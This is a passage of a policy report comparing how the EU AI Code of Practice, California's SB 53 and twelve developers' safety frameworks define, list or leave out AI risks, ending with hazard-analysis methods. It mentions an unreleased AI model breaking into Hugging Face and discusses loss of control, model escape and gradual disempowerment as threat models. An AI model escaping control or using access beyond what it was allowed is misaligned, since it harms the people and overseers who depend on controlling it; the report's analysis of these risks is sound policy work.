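The Code's wording supports both answers. It treats growth with capability as a separate, contributing characteristic, so a risk presumably must do more than grow with capability to count as "specific". But people carried out cyberattacks long before AI, and the Code's description of that risk includes making attacks much easier for newcomers, so the drafters evidently did not require that only the most advanced models can cause the harm. If the same reading applies to mental health, withdrawal qualifies when a better model makes it much more common.

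The comparison with the most advanced models also creates a problem over time. Once cheap models have natural voices and long memories too, those abilities will no longer be specific to the most advanced models, and the harm could stop counting as systemic just as it reaches the most people. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem.

The developer probably could not address social withdrawal under harmful manipulation instead. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot that people simply enjoy talking to involves no strategy or target, even if they see less of their friends as a result.

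If the developer classifies the risk as systemic, it must explain how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. It normally defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, but it may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. This flexibility helps with harms that depend on how people live with a model over several years. The four specified risks require tiers, so OpenAI's published framework, which has none for manipulation, appears not to meet the code's requirements unless the version it gives regulators includes them.

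If the developer rejects the risk, the Code does not require it to measure withdrawal after release, because the monitoring requirement applies only to risks already on the list. A signatory must still report serious harm to a person's mental health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, and must consider such incidents the next time it compiles candidate risks. A suicide attempt could therefore reopen the question, but a slight increase in loneliness across a million people would probably not lead to any reports.

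### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Discrimination was a fifth compulsory risk in the code's second draft, from December 2024. Signatories had to assess "large-scale, illegal discrimination", for example when many employers or lenders rely on the same biased model. They also had to consider a second tier of risks, including invasion of privacy, child sexual abuse material, economic instability and damage to the environment.

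The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, moved discrimination to the second tier and made that tier optional. Under the draft, developers commit to "selecting" systemic risks that are "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". They must therefore judge significance before doing most of the work that would inform that judgment. EPA's 2025 proposal to exclude chemical exposures that seem unlikely to matter has the same weakness.

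The drafters justified the change partly by citing the definition in Article 3(65), which they read as covering only risks that arise from high-impact capabilities. They also said that the risks they had made optional were better handled by other laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the European office of the digital rights group CDT, goes through those laws one at a time. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines, and many AI developers run neither. How the GDPR applies to AI models is still unsettled. The rules for high-risk systems apply to a product built on a model, not to the model itself, and many products are not high-risk. Even where the rules apply, Article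 9's exception for risks that a provider cannot reasonably reduce may excuse a company that buys access to a biased model and cannot remove the bias.

As in the hospital problem, each party assumes that the other has dealt with a harm. CDT makes a strong case that there are gaps by examining what each law requires. But it does not show that model developers are always better placed to act. Whether a biased model leads to unlawful hiring also depends on how the employer uses it, and the developer may never see the applications.

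### What "specific" was supposed to mean

Critics also disputed the drafters' reading of the definition. Recital 110 of the AI Act, which explains systemic risk, includes harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among its examples. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) traces most of the recital to a code of conduct for advanced AI from the G7's Hiroshima process. Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer.

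In a joint letter to the Commission, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), campaign groups and academics argued that a risk can be systemic because of a model's reach or equivalent impact. They cited a letter in which the Act's lead negotiators in the Parliament and the Council wrote that systemic risks do not need to be narrowed further by severity.

The drafters have the stronger argument about whether the test exists, because the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" is in the article itself. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot delete part of it. The negotiators' letter is good evidence of what they meant, but they wrote it after the Act was law. Article 51, which the campaigners also cited on impact, determines which models fall under the rules, not which risks their developers must list.

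The drafters' case that discrimination fails the test is much weaker. Lawmakers used it as an example of systemic risk, so they presumably thought it could pass. CDT also points to research on prejudice against speakers of African American English, which found that larger models can process the dialect better and still show more prejudice against it. If that finding holds for the newest models, the harm grows with capability. In December, the drafters had made assessing discrimination compulsory under the same definition, so the definition alone cannot explain why they removed that requirement in March.

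Critics suspected that the drafters were pressed to make the Code easier to sign. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues describe a workshop where a participant they could not name spoke of reducing the requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. This suggests that competitiveness was discussed, but an unattributed remark does not establish why the drafters moved discrimination. The drafters stated a criterion and published it for comment, so the change belongs in the second of the four grades of evidence.

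### Hugging Face's opposite complaint

In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, which hosts many models from small developers, objected to most of the risks still on the compulsory list. It agreed that cyberattacks belonged there, because researchers could measure the danger and describe plausible ways for it to happen. It wanted the drafters to move the other three risks to the optional list, at least until a review two years later.

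Its reasons differed by risk. On biological weapons, it cited a study that found the AI models of the time posed no immediate danger. On manipulation, it saw no convincing evidence that better models played a major role in problems such as misinformation on social platforms. It also objected that developers could define both "harmful" and "manipulation" for themselves. It considered loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

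Hugging Face worried that only rich companies could afford to produce reports about such uncertain dangers. A small developer that relied on published science would have no accepted way to prove that it had been careful. This is a fair objection to any duty to assess a risk that has no agreed method of assessment, and it resembles the platforms' complaint about the Digital Services Act. Hugging Face also had an interest in lighter duties for the developers who use its service.

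Parts of its case look much weaker after the 2026 persuasion experiments and an unreleased OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face itself. The break-in falls well short of people permanently losing control of an AI, but it makes the comparison with science fiction hard to defend. A drafter who waited for settled evidence in 2025 would have left both risks optional until 2027.

Hugging Face wanted the compulsory risks to have established measurements, while campaigners wanted the list to include harms that were already happening. Discrimination fits both criteria well, since researchers have studied it for years. But the drafters cared most about risks that were new in the most advanced models, and discrimination looks like an older problem.

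### What the final text restored

The final Code is a compromise that changed the search for risks more than the compulsory list.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risks | Five, including discrimination | Four | Four |
| Wider range of risks | Developers must consider them | For "potential consideration" | Developers must draw on them when compiling candidates |
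| "Specific to high-impact capabilities" | One of several considerations | A condition for selecting further risks | An essential characteristic |

Developers must now consider the wider range of risks and describe how they searched it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also set criteria of acceptability for every systemic risk they identify, whereas the third draft had made risk tiers optional for any risk outside the compulsory four. The code's examples now include public mental health and concentration of power, neither of which appears in the third draft's optional list as Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues quote it.

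Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, and the condition about capabilities remained. A developer can therefore list discrimination as a candidate risk, decide that it isn't specific to advanced models, and assess it no further.

Outside evaluators are unlikely to catch a bad decision of this kind. CDT complained that under the third draft, evaluators would examine only the risks the developer had identified. The final text still ties their tests to the listed risks. Signatories also do not have to show the public the risks they considered and rejected. They publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summaries need only include high-level results.

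Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their assessments and give the AI Office this information on request. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers started only on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model or have one recalled. Requesting the list of rejected candidate risks, with the reason for each, would be an easy way to test whether developers are using the condition about capabilities in good faith.

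In a statement published with the final Code, the experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to make clear that it would apply these duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the experts cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years.

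It is sensible to spare hundreds of smaller companies a procedure designed for a few very large ones. But the drafters also suggested raising the threshold and letting companies contest their classification. Either change would reduce the number of companies covered without narrowing the range of harms assessed. If the Commission narrows the risks instead, the largest developers will also have less to assess, even though their models reach the most people.

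### Fifty people in a single incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses a much narrower definition. The definition in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) limits the broad phrase "foreseeable and material risk" to the risk that a developer's activities with a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

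The incident also has to be of a listed kind. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by a law firm, describes the list:

- help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from its developer's control.

The law excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

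Under California's statute, a catastrophe requires one of three kinds of event and a specified amount of damage to occur together. A model that escapes its developer's control but harms nobody does not meet the definition, and neither does a flawed medical chatbot that injures thousands of patients one by one. Some summaries make the definition look broader than it is. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, presents the amount of damage and the three kinds of event as separate items, as though any one of them were enough.

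California's list therefore resembles three of the EU's four specified risks but omits harmful manipulation. A developer can include other harms in its published policy, but the law does not require it to search for or include them.

### From 100 people to 50, and from a scheme to an incident

An earlier version of the bill set a higher threshold but could count more diffuse harm. It covered more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

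The earlier wording would have let prosecutors and developers treat the 500 million thefts in the $200 billion fraud described above as one scheme. The legislature halved the number of victims required, so the definition covers smaller disasters, but it also removed the words that would most naturally have let an assessor add up small losses.

A slow or diffuse harm can be very large and still fail the single-incident test. Suppose 300 million people use a chatbot, and its occasional bad advice about health gives each of them an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying in any year:

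300,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 300 deaths a year

That makes 3,000 deaths over ten years, and no incident kills more than one person. The comparison is with a model that has a 1% chance each year of helping someone carry out a chemical attack that kills 100 people.

| | Chemical attack | Bad health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 300 |
| Most deaths in one incident | 100 | 1 |
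| Listed kind of event | Yes | No |
| Can count as a catastrophic risk | Yes | No |

Expected deaths are not the only reasonable measure. A chemical attack could also cause panic and encourage imitators, and a pandemic could kill so many people that even a very small chance of one would outweigh the 300. Bad advice, once someone notices it, is also easier to correct than a released pathogen is to contain.

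This would be hard to notice, however. If about 8 in every 1,000 users die each year from all causes, that is 2.4 million deaths, and the chatbot adds one death for every 8,000 that would have happened anyway. No doctor or coroner would see the pattern. The developer is in the best position to look for the pattern because it has the conversations, but the definition gives it no reason to.

Under the EU Code, the same harm would at least be a candidate, because public health is one of the five types and the Code sets no minimum number of deaths. It could still fail the condition about capabilities, since weaker chatbots also give bad advice, and probably more of it. California's legislature made the exclusion in public, where voters can object to it, whereas a company in the EU may make it in a document that only the AI Office can ask to see.

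### Why a narrow definition might suit this law

Before SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group recommended prioritizing transparency, incident reporting, and whistleblower protection. SB 53 was an attempt to turn those recommendations into law. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

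This history explains why the law relies on disclosure, but not why a catastrophe has to be a single incident. One practical argument for the limit is that it suits the law's reporting process. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send summaries of certain assessments of catastrophic risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to a legislative summary on CalMatters. An emergency office can prepare for an explosion or a cyberattack, but it can do little for people who receive slightly bad medical advice over ten years. A fixed number of victims also makes it clearer to developers and officials what to report than a phrase such as "significant impact" does.

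The argument is weaker for the published frameworks. Researchers, customers and other regulators also read those, and they could use information about slow harms. Legislators could have kept the single-incident limit for reports to the emergency office and asked developers to discuss cumulative harm in their frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act created another difficulty with small risks to many people. As the Future of Privacy Forum described it in October 2025, when it was still a bill, harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That is a stricter test than foreseeability, since an assessor can foresee many things that will probably never happen. The result also depends on whether the assessor considers one user or all of them. Any particular user of the chatbot is extremely unlikely to die, but at least one death among 300 million users is almost certain.

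## What twelve AI developers' frameworks count and leave out

Developers may list more dangers than California's law or the EU code requires, but few do. Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by the end of 2025. Most name two to four dangers, usually weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and give little or no reason for leaving out others.

### SaferAI's scores

The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each framework against 65 weighted criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

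Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

Three parts of the study concern the list of risks. One is coverage, for which the researchers checked each framework for four main dangers from chatbots: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and loss of control, including through AI that automates AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest, at 75%.

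Companies did worse at explaining what they had left out. OpenAI scored 50%, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%. The rest scored 10% or less, including five that scored zero.

The companies scored lowest on finding unknown risks. To score well, a company had to promise an open-ended search before release and show that the searchers had enough time, access and expertise. Nine companies scored zero, and Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA scored 10% or less.

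### Meta's short list

Meta's 2025 framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion, loss of control and automated AI research, so Stelling and colleagues gave it 25% for coverage.

Meta includes a risk if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI uses the same tests but also requires a risk to be measurable. Meta does not say which test each risk it leaves out fails, and it scored 10% for explaining its exclusions. OpenAI kept automated AI research on its list under nearly the same tests, so the tests alone can't explain why Meta left it out.

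Meta did much better at risk modelling, which means working out how a danger could lead to harm. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, maps the paths that could lead to it, and describes scenarios along them. In one scenario, an AI carries out an entire attack on a well-defended company network for much less than such a service costs on the black market. Meta's 41% for risk modelling was the highest score of the twelve developers and had a large effect on its total for identifying risks.

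| Part of the risk identification score | Weight | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering known risks | 20% | 25% | 75% |
| Explaining exclusions | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Searching for unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Modelling risks | 40% | 41% | 13% |
| Total | 100% | 23% | 22% |

Meta scores one point higher overall than Google DeepMind, even though Google DeepMind lists all four main dangers, because Meta's thorough work on a few hazards made up for its short list. Coverage counts for only 5% of the overall score, so matching Google DeepMind's coverage would have raised Meta's score by only 2.5 points, from 21% to 23.5%.

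Meta's zero for unknown risks is debatable. In its framework, Meta promises workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes, and a similar exercise before it builds a model that may far exceed existing ones. Stelling and colleagues quote these promises under risk modelling. They also give Meta the top score, 63%, for watching for new risks after release. Since Meta does commit to looking for new risks, the zero seems to reflect the lack of a dedicated, open-ended test of the finished model.

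### The choice of yardstick

SaferAI chose the standard it used to judge the companies. The criteria come from a risk management framework by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is also an author of the study. Stelling and colleagues call the standard aspirational and base it on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

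The study measures what companies promise rather than what they do, so a careless company that promises a lot can outscore a careful one that publishes little. Scoring also takes judgment, but the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. In the entry for Google DeepMind, for example, they count harmful manipulation among the risks covered and then state that persuasion is excluded.

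For slow and diffuse harms, the bigger limitation is the choice of four main dangers, which closely match the four that the EU code makes compulsory. A framework can score well on coverage without mentioning discrimination, mental health or unemployment. Cohere lists child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination but got the lowest coverage score, 10%. NVIDIA lists large-scale unlawful discrimination and got 25%. Readers can use the score to identify frameworks that miss some potential catastrophes, but a high score is almost no evidence that a framework covers more ordinary harms.

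The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives more recent ratings, based on evidence gathered up to June 2026. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The ranking resembles SaferAI's but only weakly confirms it, because the institute grades frameworks under the same four headings. The index grades "current harms", such as safety incidents and poor privacy, separately from the frameworks.

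### Eight developers' lists

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists the dangers in all twelve frameworks. The table combines this list with SaferAI's findings and the Future of Life Institute's comparison of how companies choose which risks to cover. It shows the frameworks as of December 2025.

| Developer | Risks listed | Test for inclusion and reasons for exclusions | How a risk could be added |
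|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; automated AI research; cyberattacks, still under evaluation | Most pressing catastrophic risks, after consulting experts; persuasion "not yet sufficiently understood" | No dedicated search before release |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Areas where "early research" suggested severe harm was most likely; little on what it left out | Review at least once a year |
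| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Four published tests, not applied to individual exclusions | Workshops with experts, then new tests |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | No reasons for exclusions | Review every six months |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Severe risks to public safety; no reasons for exclusions | Adversarial testing may reveal new risks |
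| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Thresholds for expected deaths and economic damage; no reasons for exclusions | Monitoring of released models for similar risks |
| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; manipulation; large-scale unlawful discrimination | Almost no reasons for exclusions | May test for "emerging risks" |
| Cohere | Malware; child sexual exploitation; illegal discrimination; insecure code | Research on nuclear risks and self-replicating AI too immature | Continuous monitoring, mostly for security flaws |

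Most of these exclusions rank as unexplained on the four grades of evidence. Anthropic and Cohere justify some of theirs by saying that researchers understand the risks too poorly. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that ignorance is no reason to leave a risk out. They would accept an estimate that the chance of catastrophe from extreme persuasion is below some stated figure. A made-up number could give false comfort, but even a very wide range would show how much unexamined risk a company was accepting. Anthropic gave its reason in 2025, and the persuasion experiments of 2026 have weakened it.

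Some developers have added harms to their lists. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The new threshold covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with people. That wording could include influence that builds up over many conversations, but the expected harm still has to be severe. Meta has since added provisions on loss of control, as the Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026, so SaferAI's coverage score for Meta is probably out of date.

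A developer can add harms to its list while weakening its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that when Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework, it also made several thresholds vaguer. The revised framework also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 omitted cyberattacks from its core threat models, the dangers it analyses in depth, although one of the company's AI models had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws that year. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice. A severity threshold can therefore exclude sudden harms as well as slow ones.

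None of the frameworks compared here names a systemic risk that a developer identified under the EU code in addition to the four compulsory ones. OpenAI's 2026 framework lists exactly those four. Cohere has signed the code and lists discrimination, but it published its framework months before the final code. A signatory could still have reported a fifth risk privately to the AI Office.

### Comparison with a broad catalogue

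The MIT AI Risk Repository shows how many risks a wider search can find. Slattery and colleagues (2024) built the first edition by extracting 777 risks from 43 existing classifications and sorting them into seven domains and 23 subdomains. Later editions have more than doubled the number of entries.

| Domain | Subdomains | Example | In the eight frameworks above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | A system that works worse for some groups | NVIDIA and Cohere |
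| Privacy and security | 2 | Leaked personal data | Only Cohere's insecure code |
| Misinformation | 2 | Loss of a shared sense of reality | None |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Weapons, cyberattacks and fraud | All eight |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance on AI | None |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | Inequality and concentrated power | None |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 5 | AI that pursues its own goals | Five, as automated research or loss of control |

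None of the eight frameworks includes socioeconomic and environmental harms, the domain with the most subdomains. The number of subdomains reflects how the researchers divided the subject and doesn't show that this domain is the most dangerous. Developers also address some of these problems elsewhere, for example in privacy policies, though usually without committing to hold back a model.

### Gradual disempowerment

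Developers often leave out social harms because they don't look severe enough. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that slow changes could still end in a permanent catastrophe, even if no AI system ever rebels against its owners.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
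2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more roles, and competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
3. People lose influence as others come to need them less. A strike, for example, achieves little if machines can do the work.
4. Losses in one area weaken resistance in another. Companies that earn most of their income from AI can use it to influence the laws that might have protected workers.
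5. People eventually have too little power left to reverse the process.

The researchers compare this with states that rely on oil revenue. Such governments depend less on taxing their citizens and often give less weight to what those citizens want.

Companies clearly do replace workers when it saves money, but lost wages need not mean lost power. Retired people do no paid work but still have considerable political influence through their votes and savings. If everyone owned a share of the AI economy, people might keep control of it without working. The reply is that voting and property rights also depend on institutions that enforce them, and those institutions could come to depend less on people.

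Another objection is that people could ask loyal AI advisers to warn them and help them resist. Such advisers would help with changes that nobody had noticed, but they would help less with a visible race that nobody can safely leave. A company's AI could accurately warn that replacing staff weakens workers' influence everywhere, and the company might still replace them because its competitors will.

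The evidence consists mostly of historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives, which do not establish how likely the outcome is. An assessor would also struggle to fit this harm into a framework like OpenAI's. If the argument is right, the harm would count as irremediable, but no capability test of one model could closely track it. Each developer could also truthfully say that its own model made little difference, just as each oil company can say that its own wells did. The researchers suggest measuring how much influence people retain over the economy, culture and government, which would require public data that no single developer has.

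### Accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). An existential risk threatens humanity's survival or permanently destroys its prospects. Kasirzadeh calls such a risk decisive if it arrives through one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, and accumulative if smaller harms build up until society can no longer recover from a shock.

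The smaller harms include manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, declining trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. None would be an existential catastrophe alone, but they interact and gradually weaken the institutions that help a society recover from crises. A shock that the society could once have absorbed then causes it to collapse.

Suppose a country can withstand a cyberattack of up to 100 units of damage. Five slow harms each reduce its remaining resilience by 10%:

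100 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59

An attack that causes 70 units of damage would have been manageable before the slow harms and is now too much. An assessor who studied only cyberattacks would have rated it survivable, and one who studied any one of the slow harms alone would have found a loss of only a tenth. Assessors who leave slow harms off a list can therefore misjudge a sudden harm that is on it. Copying the whole MIT catalogue into a framework wouldn't solve this unless somebody also studied how the entries affect each other.

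The units are invented, and nobody has a way to measure a society's resilience. This is the main difficulty for assessors who want to use Kasirzadeh's argument, because almost any social problem might weaken society a little. Societies also repair themselves. Voters replace governments, companies fix insecure software, and a small crisis can leave a country better prepared for a larger one. A collapse might also be terrible without being permanent. This last objection weakens the case for calling the risk "existential" more than the case for studying harms together, because a harm can belong on a risk list without threatening human survival.

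### A listed risk reported too low

Automated AI research also builds up gradually, as AI speeds up the work month by month, but most developers in the table list it in some form. Anthropic has a numerical threshold for it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI doing the research.

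In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, the company was less confident in that rating than before, partly because its models had become too capable for the best tests. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

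The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

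In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It disputed how far those models were from the threshold, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the previous edition, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

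METR also studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October. Most of its team concluded that the pace was probably about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Brinsa, the evaluators would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The difference between the public and private versions of the August report is stronger evidence of understatement, because a finding about October can't prove that a statement about July was false.

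Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable if faster AI research is itself dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

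Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Shortly before METR published, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

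The record does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Anthropic gave METR the private report and let METR publish a critical conclusion. But the public wording omitted an uncertainty that the company knew about, and readers learned of it only three months later.

METR could dispute Anthropic's statement because the threshold was a number. Google DeepMind had a similar threshold, with the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress. In September 2025 it replaced this with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". An outside reviewer would find it much harder to show that the company had reached the new threshold.

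## Methods for finding what a risk list leaves out

METR could dispute Anthropic's account of automated research because that risk was already on the company's list. A harm missing from the list has no rating to dispute, so someone has to find it first. Engineers have several methods for finding missing hazards, but nobody has a complete list of true hazards to check the results against. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains that this makes it hard to judge whether any method finds everything. Researchers mostly compare one method with another, which can reveal hazards that one method missed but not those that both missed.

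### Guide words and control loops

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, began in the chemical industry in the early 1960s. A team goes through a design part by part, states what each part should do, and combines that statement with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". Each combination suggests a way the system could depart from its design. The team then asks what could cause the departure and what would follow.

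System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a newer method developed by Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who criticised safety cases. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and where the system's boundary lies. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback the controllers get. Then they use four fixed categories to identify how each control action could be unsafe, and work out scenarios in which that would happen.

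In the hospital example, the software gives each patient an urgency score, and a nurse uses the scores to move patients up the queue. The table applies HAZOP to the score and STPA to the nurse's action.

| Method | Prompt | What the team might write down |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | No | The nurse receives no score |
| HAZOP | More | A mild case gets too high a score and displaces an urgent one |
| HAZOP | Late | The score arrives after the patient has got worse |
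| STPA | Action not taken | The nurse leaves a very ill patient in place because the score is low |
| STPA | Action taken when unsafe | The nurse moves up the wrong patient |
| STPA | Too early, too late or out of order | The nurse reorders the queue before new test results arrive |
| STPA | Stopped too soon or applied too long | The nurse keeps a patient at the front after the condition has improved |

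Neither set of prompts leads directly to the nurses' fading skill. A HAZOP team is particularly likely to miss it, because the skill fades while the software works as designed. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, point out that HAZOP rests on the assumption that a system's intended function does not cause accidents. STPA does not, and its users can choose any loss that matters to the people affected. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA study of a radiotherapy machine, includes mental distress to patients or staff among its hazards. A hospital team could likewise list the loss of unaided judgment, and would then notice that managers get no feedback on it.

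An assessor who would rather not find this harm can limit the losses to injuries from wrong scores. The assessor can also leave it outside the system boundary, which STPA's handbook allows analysts to draw around the parts that the designers control. In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) applied STPA and a variant of HAZOP to a robot that helps people put on clothes. They argue that both methods deal with human error only indirectly and can miss long-term organisational problems. For harms to society at large, such as declining trust in news, STPA helps only if somebody has already named the loss.

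### How many hazards each method found

Leveson and Thomas write in the *STPA Handbook* that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the others found and many more. Heikkilä and colleagues note that the handbook gives no direct references for this. They had separate teams apply HAZOP and STPA to driverless vehicles that move containers around a port, and the teams found mostly similar scenarios.

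*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) contradicts the handbook. The study analysed a car's collision-avoidance system with STPA and with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method that works through the ways each component could fail. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, but only 13 were the same, so STPA missed eight that FMEA found and FMEA missed nine that STPA found. The study covered only one system, and different analysts might have produced different lists, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every comparison.

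*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways of listing risks at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five participants, with matching jobs, held workshops on the same day and worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. One group used the Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT), a quick brainstorming method with guide words, and listed 61 risks in two hours. The other used a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and listed 72 in six hours.

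Fewer than half the risks on either the FMEA or the SWIFT list had a match on the other. The FMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the hazards it wanted to analyse further, and the SWIFT list had no full match for any of them. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. The study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the people or the time they had, but it does show that the participants' confidence was poor evidence that they had found the most serious hazards.

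Both groups also missed dangers that the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, but the diagram covered only what the clinic controlled. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although staff took blood samples. The FMEA group did discuss how well patients understood their treatment, a central safety issue in earlier work, but "parked" the subject because it didn't fit the format. It never reached the final results. This omission didn't require a motive, but an assessor who wanted to leave out a risk could give the same reason.

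### Estimating what two lists missed

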